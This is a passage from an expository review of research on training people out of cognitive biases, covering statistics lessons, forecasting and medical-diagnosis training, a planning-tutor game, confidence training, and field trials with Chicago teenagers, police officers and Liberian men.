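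Fong and colleagues acknowledge two limits to these results. People took the test straight after the lesson, with the rule fresh in their minds. Also, each problem was one that some untrained people could solve, so a short lesson might do little for problems that almost everyone gets wrong.

### A telephone survey about sport

Fong and colleagues picked 193 men from the class list of an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan and tested them without warning. An interviewer phoned half of them in the first week of the semester and half in the last. She said she was surveying students' opinions on sport, and nobody suspected a link with the course.

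One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A typical answer was that he becomes complacent. The statistical answer is that a player who wins the award has probably had an unusually good year, so his next one is likely to be closer to his normal level. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. On a similar question, about why the best batting average two weeks into a season is always higher than anyone manages over a whole season, the share rose from 50% to 70%.

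This is a stricter test of transfer than most described so far, because the students were at home, had no reminder and didn't know they were being tested. The early call went to a random half of the students, so the two halves should have been alike, though weaker students may have left the course between the early and late calls.

But even at the end of the course, most students explained the rookie's decline without statistics. Students did not improve on two other questions. One was whether the better of two squash players should prefer a tie-breaker of one point or five. The answer is five, because luck matters less over more points, another example of the law of large numbers. Fong and colleagues say they can't explain why a semester of statistics didn't help with this question. The survey took place during the course, so it can't show what students remember a year later.

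People with much more training do better still. Fong and colleagues asked why a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. Only 5% of students who had never taken statistics suggested that the first meal might have been good by luck, compared with 80% of research scientists. The scientists were probably more able as well as better trained. But when the question described a traveller who chose dishes by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, half of the untrained students thought of luck, because they already had the idea and the story brought it to mind.

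### Two weeks later

In 1991 Fong and Nisbett tested how well training in the law of large numbers lasts. They taught it through examples from either sport or ability testing, then set problems from the same subject or the other one. Students tested immediately did equally well on both. After two weeks, students kept the benefit in the subject they had studied but lost part of it in the other, where they still did better than untrained students.

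So students seem to remember the rule for at least two weeks, but they become less likely to see that it fits an unfamiliar subject. In *Statistical Reasoning*, a comment on this work, Ploger and Wilson (1991) accept that the training produced a significant improvement but object that most students still didn't apply it to the problems afterwards. A lesson may be well worth giving even if most people still answer as they did before.

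### An average of 54 trials

Nisbett's group designed its own lessons and tests, which may have suited each other unusually well. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials of debiasing lessons for students, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials that measured how often students committed a bias, training had an average effect of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

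An effect of 0.26 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, training would lift a student from the middle of an untrained class to above about 60% of that class, or roughly from 15th place to 12th in a class of 30. That percentage would be 56% with an effect at the bottom of the interval and 65% with one at the top.

Even this average may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in its methods could have distorted the result. They also found signs that trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. They say it remains uncertain whether students apply their training outside the classroom.

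Training did little against the habit of judging probability by resemblance, which misleads people about Linda and about brave businessmen. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post by two of the review's authors, adds that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge". These findings are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, where explaining a few problems greatly improved answers to base-rate questions and a game reduced confirmation bias for weeks. Those experiments may have found larger effects because they tested people on questions that closely matched the training. The average also covers many kinds of lesson, so it could hide the effects of a few good ones.

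Overconfidence responded better. In the University of Queensland press release *Change my mind* (2025), Ghassani Swaryandini, who led the review, suggests that people stay overconfident because nobody tells them when they are wrong, and that proper feedback can correct this. The release also recommends covering several biases at once and favouring practice over explanation. The journal summary is more cautious and calls for further research into which teaching methods work best. Trials of games and trials of lectures can differ in their students, tests and length, so a gap between their average results doesn't show that the games themselves caused it.

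### Rings, remedies and arguments

A Spanish project shows what a single lesson can do when it concentrates on one mistake. Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, wanted to stop teenagers from seeing causes where there are none. The lesson began with a trick:

1. Instructors handed out metal rings and said that the material improved physical and mental abilities.
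2. Students solved a maze and played a memory game, always with the ring on, so they had nothing to compare their results with.
3. Two volunteers did balance and flexibility exercises without the ring and then with it. Any improvement could have come from warming up.
4. The instructors admitted that the ring did nothing and explained how a fair test would have exposed it.

The students also discussed a cold remedy. Most people get over a cold anyway, so their recovery after taking the remedy does not show that it works unless one knows how many recover without it.

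After the lesson, the students played a doctor testing a useless medicine. Vinas and colleagues had found that a cash bonus made no difference in the same kind of task. Martínez and colleagues tried the lesson on 287 students and then on another 1,668 in 40 schools, where control classes had a workshop on astronomy and space travel before the test. They report medium-to-large reductions in the illusion, and the benefit lasted for six months in a follow-up with 353 students. They had kept some classes out of the first round to have untrained students for comparison at the follow-up, which few studies of retention do.

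A student could also score well on this task by learning to dismiss every medicine. An earlier trial of the lesson, with 62 teenagers at a summer camp, makes that less likely, because the trained students accurately rated a medicine that did work. They also gave the useless medicine to fewer patients, which let them see what happened without it. Still, the cold remedy in the lesson and the medicine in the test are similar, so the results don't show whether students would apply the lesson to a lucky football shirt or a new way of revising for exams.

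Younger children may be able to learn such lessons too. In *Overcoming cognitive biases to develop students' critical thinking skills*, Mayenson Bremnes, Betrancourt and Sander (2026) worked with 92 fifth-graders for 12 weeks. The children learned not to mistake correlation for causation, to look for evidence against their own ideas, and to check sources instead of trusting an authority. They improved significantly on 14 of 16 tests. However, the number of significant results gives little indication of how large the improvements were, and the tests covered the same three topics as the lessons.

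*Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students*, a 2026 conference paper, reports another trial, which did look beyond its own topic. The training introduced university students to fast and slow thinking, common biases and practical tips, and gave them eight practice tasks with detailed feedback. A control group learned a reading strategy. Among the 149 students, those who received the rational-thinking training improved by 0.46 standard deviations more than the controls on a test of rational-thinking skills.

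The training had no effect (0.00) on how well the students evaluated arguments, which meant judging how well the reasons supported a claim. This was despite a correlation of 0.30 before the training between rational thinking and skill at evaluating arguments. Both groups did better the second time, perhaps because they had learned from the test itself. Early results from 108 students in a second experiment are similar.

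The estimated gain is zero, but the data would also fit a gain of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on correlations between reasoning skills. People who are good at one kind of reasoning may be good at another because they are able or well read, which a short course does not change.

Stoycheff, in *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention*, reports more encouraging results, though only for teachers. In an experiment with 1,038 teachers and learners, everyone watched a scene that invites a biased judgment, and some then saw an extra segment that gave a different perspective on it. The extra segment had a medium-sized effect on teachers' decisions (0.51) and a very small one on learners' (0.11). Teachers who saw it were also less biased on unrelated tasks afterwards, but learners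 were not. New facts about the scene might explain why teachers changed their minds about it, but they can't explain the improvement on unrelated tasks.

### An hour of training for forecasters

Forecasting tournaments, unlike classroom tests, use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. US intelligence agencies ran such tournaments between 2011 and 2015, with volunteers predicting real events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, a competing university team, randomly assigned its forecasters to training or no training.

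The training took less than an hour and taught people to start a forecast from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. For example, someone who wants to know whether a president will lose office this year would first ask how often presidents in that position lose office. The training also covered how to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, why averaging independent opinions helps, and which biases to watch for.

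The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it happens, and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.5.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that trained forecasters did better than untrained ones in all four years. Their scores were about 10 to 12% better in the first two years and 6 or 7% better in the last two, although the paper's summary gives the range as 6 to 11%. A 10% improvement is modest on any one question, like giving 71.5% instead of 70% to something that then happens. Over a hundred questions, it can still separate good forecasters from average ones, and the training takes only an hour.

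The advantage lasted until the end of each tournament, up to about nine months after it began. It didn't necessarily last for four years, because the project revised its training every year. The forecasters were also unusually keen and well educated. Chang and colleagues included only those who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and about two thirds of the later participants had done some graduate study.

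It isn't clear which part of the training helped. In the last year, forecasts that people explained with a comparison class were more accurate than others, but people may use comparison classes on easier questions. In the first year, some forecasters took a different course, where they learned to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases. They improved as much as those who learned about probability.

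Training also didn't work by making people spend more time on the tournament. In the last year, trained and untrained forecasters both spent around four hours a week on it. In the first year, trained forecasters updated their forecast on each question more often, which seems to explain part of their advantage, but the pattern didn't hold reliably in later years.

The tournament was a realistic test in that nobody knew the answers beforehand. But participants were trained in forecasting and then tested on forecasting, on a website that kept score. The results provide little evidence about whether the same people judge the odds more carefully in other decisions, such as buying a house.

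### Teaching doctors about biases or about diseases

Doctors make consequential judgments quickly, and medical schools have taught them about cognitive biases for years. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested a typical course on final-year medical students in Canada. In a 90-minute seminar, the students learned to watch for two traps. One is stopping the search after finding one problem, such as spotting a broken bone on a hand X-ray but missing a dislocated finger. The other is settling on a common illness because it comes to mind easily. The students practised on cases, got feedback, and were told that the same traps occur throughout medicine.

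More than three weeks later, they met both traps in an exam.

| What students did in the exam | Trained (145 students) | Untrained (46 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second problem when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Reported a second problem when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon but correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Students in both groups reported nonexistent second problems more often than they looked for real ones. Many apparently did keep looking, but needed more knowledge to interpret what they saw.

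The study isn't conclusive. Sherbino and colleagues trained the first eight groups of students to come through the department and used the next three as controls, instead of assigning students at random. With so few controls, they could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. They also suggest that beginners may be the wrong people to teach, because beginners already reason slowly and the course is meant to restrain fast judgments.

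Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, took the opposite approach and taught doctors about diseases. The 91 doctors were in their second year of specialist training in Brazil. Each spent two hours diagnosing written cases of either jaundice or long-lasting diarrhoea. For every case, they listed the findings for and against several possible diseases and picked out those that distinguish the diseases. Then they compared their lists with those of experts.

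A week later, in what looked like two unrelated studies, the doctors first read a case of either hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. They then diagnosed six new cases, three of which resembled the disease they had just read about but were something else. Doctors who had studied that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on the misleading cases, while the others scored 0.24. They also gave the disease from the first case as their diagnosis half as often.

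The doctors who scored 0.24 had done the same exercise on the other group of diseases. They had spent two hours comparing alternatives and looking for evidence against their first idea, but this didn't protect them when the diseases changed. They had studied the relevant diseases for the three cases that didn't resemble what they had just read. On those cases they scored 0.41 and the other doctors scored 0.36, which isn't a significant difference. The exercise seems to have mattered mainly when something was leading the doctors towards a wrong answer.

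Two other experiments also suggest that knowledge protects doctors:

- In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, 62 Dutch hospital doctors faced four misleading cases. Those who knew more about the features that distinguish the diseases gave the tempting wrong answer 0.35 times on average, and those who knew less gave it 0.97 times.
- In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a prompt to write down alternative diagnoses didn't improve accuracy. A list of possible diseases did, but only if the right one was on it.

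Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge brings small but consistent benefits. Norman was also one of Sherbino's co-authors. Other reviewers are less sure. Tung and Melchiorre (2022), in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, found 17 studies, of which eight reported more accurate diagnoses, five reported no improvement, and the rest measured something else. They class eight studies as education about biases, and six of these were successful, but the eight include the Brazilian experiment, whose exercise was about diseases.

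Training in biases themselves has had at least one clear success. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals in a randomized trial by Jenkins made fewer mistakes in diagnosing written cases of bipolar disorder in children after being taught about cognitive errors and how to avoid them. The course prepared them for one difficult diagnosis, so it may have been more like the Brazilian exercise than a general seminar.

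None of the 17 studies tested decisions about real patients or followed doctors for long, so nobody knows whether either kind of teaching prevents harm. Mamede and colleagues expect that doctors would need repeated exercises.

Computers could make repeated practice easier to provide. In *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, 1,066 medical students worked through up to 20 simulated patients each and got better at justifying their diagnoses and choosing tests. The study was observational, so some of the improvement may reflect ordinary progress through medical school.

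### When teaching carries over

The lessons that helped with new problems mostly gave people something specific to use, such as a rule about samples, a comparison with untreated patients or a feature that separates two diseases. Lessons that mainly described biases and told people to watch for them have a weaker record. This fits Stanovich's emphasis on mindware, the learned rules and knowledge that people use to reason.

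It also makes the zero effect on argument evaluation less surprising. Judging an argument requires knowing how claims and reasons fit together, and the students hadn't learned that. But the telephone survey shows that learning the right rule isn't enough. The squash question and the rookie question both depend on luck evening out over many trials, yet students improved on only one.

A teacher may therefore face a trade-off between broad rules, which could help almost anywhere if people recognised where they apply, and narrow ones, which help reliably in the few situations they were made for. The law of large numbers applies to restaurants, athletes and slot machines, but people have no obvious cue to treat judging a restaurant as a sampling problem. The features that distinguish two bowel diseases apply to few situations, but a doctor who sees a patient with those symptoms has an obvious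 reason to think of them. Worked examples from several subjects might help people recognise where a broad rule applies, although Fong and Nisbett's students still lost some of their ability to apply the rule to a new subject within two weeks.

The evidence for this trade-off is indirect, because the courses differed in length, students and tests. The forecasters who learned to question their assumptions are an exception, since they were taught no specific rule but did as well as those who learned about probability. A fairer comparison would give similar students the same number of hours on either general advice or a specific rule, and test them without warning several months later.

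Such a test would also need to observe people when nobody has asked them a question. The business students in Paris, the students who answered the phone, the forecasters and the doctors all faced a question that called for thought.

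## Training in when to stop and think, in laboratory tasks and field trials

Some researchers have tried to make people better at choosing when to think further, instead of teaching them to solve one kind of problem.

### A game that makes planning visible

A teacher can't normally see someone plan. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, made planning visible with a computer game. The player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps and collects the reward at each place along the way. Some rewards are negative, and each stays hidden until the player clicks on it. Each click costs a dollar of play money and stands for a step of planning that people would usually take in their heads.

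The first step brings a gain or loss of $2 or $4, the second a gain or loss of $4 or $8, and the third a gain or loss of $24 or $48, all equally likely. Players who move without looking earn nothing on average. Suppose a player may click just once. Half the time, a click at the edge of the web reveals a loss, and the player can go somewhere else, which is worth nothing on average. The other half of the time, it reveals a gain of $24 or $48. The click therefore brings in $18 on average, or $17 after the $1 fee. A click next to the spider brings in only $1.50, or 50 cents after the fee, so players earn more by looking at the edge first.

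Similar arithmetic shows when to stop. A player who has found $24 has a one in four chance of finding $48 with the next click at the edge, so the click gains $6 on average and costs $1. A player who has found $48 can't find anything better there and should go to it at once. Callaway and colleagues calculated that the best strategy for the full game follows this pattern and doesn't involve checking the smaller rewards on the way.

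Their tutoring program works out how much a player can expect to earn, after fees, by taking a particular step of planning now and playing perfectly from then on. It does this for every possible click, and for stopping, in every state of knowledge the player could reach. The size of a mistake is then:

loss = value of the best step − value of the step the player took

After a mistake, the player has to wait for two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. The program also highlights the places that were worth clicking, or tells the player to stop looking. A player who moves without planning waits 42 seconds. A player who makes an unneeded click waits a few seconds at most, because the click loses no more than the one-dollar fee and the player can still make the right click next. The waits therefore discourage thinking too little far more than thinking too much.

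### What players learned from the tutor

In most of the experiments, people practised for ten rounds and then played without feedback. Some practised with the tutor, while others got feedback only on their moves, such as "You should have moved left", or no feedback. In the scores below, 0 is what a player would get by choosing paths at random and 100 is roughly the best possible result.

| Test after practice | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
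|---|---|---|---|
| Same game, straight away | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer game, straight away | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Longer game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip, straight away | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first experiment, with 151 people, those who had practised with the tutor began by looking at the edge of the web in 98% of rounds, compared with about two thirds in the other groups. That habit explained all of the improvement in their scores. Feedback on moves did not help, perhaps because it showed players where they should have gone but not how they could have found out.

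The longer game was about routing an aeroplane and had five steps instead of three. Looking ahead cost three times as much, but the largest rewards were still at the end. This was near transfer, and the benefit remained a day later, when about five in six people came back. That delay is much shorter than the two or three months in the studies of training games.

The road trip was a harder test. People had to plan a cheap route to any city with an airport, and they paid for each hotel price they looked up. Hotels cost $100 to $380 in airport cities and $130 to $145 elsewhere, so it made sense to check the airport cities first. People who had used the tutor did slightly better than those who had practised without feedback (an effect size of 0.18), but not reliably better than those who had received feedback on their moves. Nearly all the tutor users had learned to start at the far end in the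 spider game, but they checked an airport hotel first on only 46% of road trips, compared with 39% in the other two groups.

Even this small effect came after a strong hint. Before the road-trip task, Callaway and colleagues told all participants that the game was a metaphor for life, asked what lesson they had learned, and had them describe how that lesson could help them plan a road trip. The experiment therefore isn't a true test of far transfer. Callaway and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller outside an experiment, where people would have less reason to connect the two tasks.

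It is also doubtful whether players learned when to think, as opposed to where to look. In another experiment, they kept using the tutor's strategy in a game where it wasn't especially useful. Callaway and colleagues conclude that people had learned a specific strategy and struggled to tell when it was suitable. The researchers want this problem solved before anyone uses such tutors in real life. The players seem to have replaced one default with another, as people may also do after a short explanation of the bat-and-ball problem.

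A version of the game with no simple pattern gives better evidence of flexible planning. Rewards were equally large at every step, so the best place to look next depended on what the player had already found. People who had practised with the tutor scored 77, compared with 59 for those who practised without feedback. The share of rounds in which players used a sophisticated strategy, close to the best one, rose from under 1% to 17%. People therefore scored higher even though, in most rounds, they did not plan in the way the tutor was meant to teach.

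The waits and the advice seem to work only in combination. Players who got both scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for players who got neither, and neither waits alone nor advice alone made a reliable difference. But people may not need to be punished for their mistakes if they can watch a good example. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study by the same research group, led by the psychologist Falk Lieder, in which videos of the best sequence of clicks taught people as well as immediate feedback did. A video shows the whole strategy, whereas the advice appeared one mistake at a time. Consul and colleagues went on to build tutors that teach by demonstration.

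Calculating the exact value of each step becomes impractical when there are many places to look and each look gives incomplete information. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) describes a version of the tutor that estimates these values instead. Because the estimates are rough, this version gives every bad step the same penalty.

A larger obstacle is measuring the effort of thinking. In the spider game, each look ahead costs a dollar, an amount the researchers chose. They also made players who planned for less than seven seconds wait out the rest, so nobody could save time by rushing. Callaway and colleagues say that future tutors will need better measures of the time and mental effort that planning takes. A tutor that misjudged these would teach people to check too little or too much, and its feedback would look as precise as an accurate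 tutor's.

### Learning how sure to be

A more general approach is to train people to be less confident when they are more likely to be wrong, so that they can tell when a second look is worthwhile, whatever the task.

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tried to teach this to 61 people over eight online sessions. In each of 2,160 trials, people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program kept adjusting the brightness so that everyone got about 75% right. One group earned points for coping with harder images, and the other for confidence ratings that matched their accuracy, as follows:

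| Confidence rating | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (very high) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 (high) | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 2 (low) | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 1 (very low) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

By the end, the group rewarded for accurate confidence had improved on this measure, while the other group had become worse. The gain also appeared in an untrained task, in which participants chose which of two words or shapes they had seen before. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that people can improve a general ability to judge their own accuracy.

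A simpler way to raise the score is to report higher confidence on every answer. Someone who gets 75% right and always rates their confidence "2" will average 0.64. If they always rate it "3", they will average 0.81, although their confidence still carries no information about which answers are wrong. People in the trained group did become more confident overall in the first training session.

Carpenter and colleagues knew about this problem and confirmed it with simulations, so they also measured metacognitive efficiency. This is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, allowing for how good they are at the task. Efficiency improved too, although the simulations suggested that a general rise in confidence would have lowered it. But the evidence on whether this improvement carried over to the memory task was inconclusive. The evidence for a general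 gain is therefore mainly the score that people can raise just by reporting higher confidence.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, obtained the original data and found that efficiency had jumped between the first test and the first training session. From then on it didn't reliably improve, even though people had seven more sessions of practice. Two other things had changed at the moment of the jump:

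- People started to earn rewards for their ratings, which they hadn't on the first test.
- They learned a new meaning for the scale. Someone who is guessing between two images will be right half the time, so at first a "1" naturally meant a coin toss. Under the scoring rule it meant being certain that the answer was wrong, which people rarely are.

Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a scoring rule that treated a "1" as a guess. Efficiency did not improve. The data were about six times more likely if training had no effect than if it had one.

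Only 18 people remained after dropouts and exclusions, although the researchers had decided in advance to stop collecting data once the evidence reached a set strength. They also trained no control group and compared their results with the original one instead. Their participants earned rewards from the beginning, so they may have started out with better efficiency and had less room to improve. The two studies together don't settle whether people can learn to sense their own errors, but they do show that an improvement found after eight sessions of practice is weak evidence of learning if it appeared before the practice began.

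A wider review looks more encouraging than it is. Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, combined 83 results from 46 articles, with 5,618 participants, and found an average effect of 0.585. But 60 of the 83 results come from questionnaires or interviews, which mostly record what people believe about their own thinking. Someone who has just spent a month learning to plan and check their work will probably report doing more of both. The results that come from people's actual judgments are few:

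| What the studies measured | Results | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and interview scores | 60 | 0.63 (0.40 to 0.85) |
| Efficiency | 8 | 0.62 (0.17 to 1.07) |
| Over- or underconfidence | 7 | 0.49 (0.08 to 0.90) |
| Telling right answers from wrong, without allowing for skill | 8 | 0.33 (−0.06 to 0.71) |

Zhai and colleagues also found signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished, though a statistical correction barely changed the overall average.

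Confidence training might in principle carry over from one task to another. According to *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, people who are good at judging their accuracy on one task tend to be good at it on others, although each task also draws on abilities of its own. This finding doesn't show that anyone has achieved such general training.

### From better confidence to better choices

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tested whether people act differently when they know their own limits. Participants had to remember where to drag some of the numbered circles on a screen. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each correct circle, or set reminders and earn fewer. Someone who remembers 60% of the circles unaided and never fails with reminders should use reminders whenever they earn more than 6 points per circle.

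In such tasks, people tend to use reminders too often, even when they would earn more by relying on memory. One reason is that they underestimate their memory. Another seems to be that they dislike the effort of remembering. If so, this is a rare case in which researchers can measure people giving too much weight to mental effort.

Ngai and Gilbert had 82 people predict their score before each of five practice rounds and then told them how they had done. Another 82 only practised. Afterwards, the untrained group accepted reminders at 5.1 points on average, when the best threshold was 6.7. The trained group accepted them at 6.3 points, when the best threshold was 7.1, so training halved the gap from 1.6 points to 0.8. The pattern held in a second experiment with 416 people, in which making predictions without feedback didn't help.

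This is a good result for five rounds of practice, but people made their choices within the same session, on the task they had practised. The explanation is also uncertain. If training works by correcting people's beliefs about their memory, less confident people should still have used more reminders. They did in the untrained group but not in the trained one. In an earlier study, nine rounds of similar training made people's confidence more accurate without changing their use of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert also paid a £1 bonus to the top half of scorers, partly to make the effort of remembering more worthwhile, so insight may change people's policy on when to think only if they have a reason to make the effort.

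### Teenagers in Chicago

When a teenager hits back after a shove, the response is often a default, and it can lead to an arrest or a death. Becoming a Man, a programme run by the Chicago nonprofit Youth Guidance, brings boys from poor neighbourhoods together for an hour a week during the school day. AmeriCorps (2018), the US agency for volunteering and national service, explains that the sessions borrow from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on habits of thought. They aim to help boys recognise their automatic responses and slow down when the stakes are high.

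In one exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball out of his partner's fist. Most boys try to force the hand open, and hardly any think of asking for the ball. The programme teaches boys to notice what kind of situation they are in before they react, so it aims for something close to a pure deliberation policy. It doesn't tell them never to fight, because backing down can be dangerous in some places.

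Heller, Shah and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, tested the programme in two randomized trials, in 2009–10 and 2013–15. *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* reports these effects on boys who took part:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| All arrests, during the programme | 28 to 35% lower |
| Arrests for violent crime, during the programme | 45 to 50% lower |
| Graduation rate, first trial only | 12 to 19% higher |

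These are large effects for an hour a week, and they concern arrests and diplomas, which are much less likely than questionnaire answers to be influenced by a wish to please the researcher. A third trial, of a related programme in a juvenile detention centre, also found that fewer boys returned after release.

The reductions in arrests cover only the period when the programme was running, so they could reflect either a lasting habit or one that needs a weekly reminder. The higher graduation rate shows that the programme had some lasting effect, but a boy who avoids one arrest or suspension at 15 may be more likely to graduate even if he has forgotten the exercises by 18.

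The second trial matters because promising social programmes often do worse when repeated. Even two successful trials can't show whether a much larger programme could find enough adults who can earn the trust of a room full of teenagers. AmeriCorps, summarizing preliminary results from four trials, says only that the programme "holds promise".

Those adults are also the main reason the results are hard to interpret. The boys got a dependable mentor, a group of friends who were trying to stay out of trouble, and a reason to come to school. Any of these could reduce arrests without changing how a boy thinks when someone provokes him. Heller and colleagues found little sign in surveys that the programme worked by improving self-control or emotional skills. In decision-making exercises, though, boys who had taken part seemed to respond less automatically. That supports the programme's theory,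 but the trials compared the whole programme with ordinary school life, so they can't show how much of the effect came from slowing down.

### Police officers and men at risk in Liberia

Police training offers a cleaner test, because a short course doesn't change officers' jobs, colleagues or salaries. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) reports a randomized trial with 2,070 Chicago officers. The training taught officers to consider different interpretations of a situation before settling on one. For example, a driver who reaches under the seat may be going for a weapon or picking up a phone.

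In tests afterwards, trained officers looked at more of the evidence and thought of more explanations for what people were doing. On the street, they used force less often, made fewer discretionary arrests and were less likely to be injured. They remained as active as other officers, so they hadn't just avoided difficult situations.

Of the field trials described here, this one comes closest to isolating a change in deliberation. It measured changes in both thinking and behaviour, and it involved no mentor or cash that could explain them. Officers may still have taken the course as a signal of what their superiors wanted. Besides encouraging officers to pause, the training gave them a specific question to ask, as "consider the opposite" does, which may be why it worked better than simply telling people to slow down.

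Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017), in *Reducing Crime and Violence*, designed their study to separate the effects of therapy and money. They randomly assigned 999 men in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, to receive eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both, or neither. Many of the men lived by theft or drug dealing.

A follow-up ten years later found that men who had received both the therapy and the grant were still selling drugs and committing theft and robbery at about half the rate of men who had received neither. Therapy alone had smaller and less certain effects. The grant had raised the men's earnings for only a few months, so the money itself can't easily explain a difference after ten years. The researchers suggest that the grant gave the men time to practise a different way of life while the therapy was still fresh.

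Ten years is far longer than the follow-up in any other training study described so far. The therapy taught men to pause before acting, but it also encouraged them to see themselves as ordinary members of society, to cut their hair and dress accordingly, and to practise behaving that way. A man who no longer thinks of himself as a thief may not feel tempted by an unlocked door, and so may have no impulse to override. The trial can separate the effect of therapy from that of cash, but it cannot separate the effect of better deliberation from that of a new identity and new norms.

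### Changing people or changing procedures

All these programmes try to change the person, but an organisation can also change its procedures so that a decision gets a second look whether or not anyone feels the need for one. Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025) compared the two approaches in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, a review of 38 studies. The review covered only automatic bias related to characteristics such as race, gender and age, not biases like anchoring. The studies measured decisions such as whom to hire, how to grade an essay or how to treat a patient.

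| Approach | Studies | Studies with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the procedure or the information people see | 18 | 14 |
| Changing the person making the decision | 18 | 7 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

Most of the successful procedures gave people less discretion. When teachers had to grade against detailed criteria, racial gaps in their grades disappeared. When recruiters had to decide how much each qualification mattered before reading any applications, male recruiters stopped favouring one gender. In a hospital, a fixed protocol for managing labour led to fewer caesareans and healthier babies for Black patients, without harming other patients.

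The least successful attempts to change people tried to alter their automatic associations directly, for example by training them against a stereotype. This worked in only one of four studies. Prompts at the moment of decision had mixed results. Teachers who had to pause and plan before punishing a pupil sent fewer Black students out of class. Mock jurors who were given videos and instructions about bias talked about it more, but the gap in their verdicts didn't change, and sometimes they overcorrected. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, concludes in a summary of the review that training that only raises awareness doesn't reliably make decisions fairer, while training with practice and feedback sometimes does.

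However, the count of 14 against 7 exaggerates the difference. Seven of the 14 successes come from a single article on how to display job candidates. People chose more minority candidates when the majority candidates were grouped together and the minority candidates appeared one by one, and fewer when the grouping was reversed. The display could therefore shift choices in either direction without requiring people to think better. At least two more of the successes come from studies in which longer shortlists included more women but did not make employers more likely to choose a woman.

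Most of the 38 studies used simplified tasks, often with students or online volunteers, and 84% measured results only immediately afterwards. Only two, one for each approach, found strong effects among professionals doing their real jobs. One tested the hospital protocol, and the other tested a police course of about 12 hours that combined lessons on bias with simulator practice and immediate feedback. After the course, officers treated people better in real encounters, especially poor people, and complaints of discrimination fell over the ten months of follow-up.

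A better argument for procedures is that they can take fewer resources than training. The hospital protocol took no extra time with patients, while the police course needed a simulator, instructors and two days of each officer's time. A procedure also doesn't fade from memory, although staff may stop following it, and few of the studies checked for this.

But people can write a procedure only for a decision they foresee. Employers know they will be hiring and hospitals know that women will give birth, so both can build in a check at the right moment. Nobody can do that for a boy who gets shoved in a corridor, and an officer at a car window has only a few seconds to follow any rule. In situations like these, people have to pause on their own, and pausing is the part of thinking that has been hardest to train people to carry over from one situation to another.

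## Whether the defaults are inherited, and what survives in experts

Pausing to think may be hard to teach because people evolved a habit of acting on their first answer. But training experiments can show how far people can override inherited defaults only if the defaults they test are inherited. No ordinary experiment can settle that, so researchers compare societies, compare people with other primates, and look at what remains of early beliefs after years of education.

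### Biases as products of the brain

In *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* (2018), Korteling, Brouwer and Toet trace many biases to the way networks of nerve cells work. Brains evolved to move bodies around, find food and detect danger, and people now use the same equipment for logic and statistics. Korteling and colleagues name four features of such networks that could distort reasoning:

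- association, which links things that occur together even if they have nothing to do with each other;
- compatibility, which favours information that fits what a person already thinks;
- retainment, which keeps information that the person would do better to ignore;
- focus, which gives weight to whatever is prominent and neglects relevant information that hasn't come to mind.

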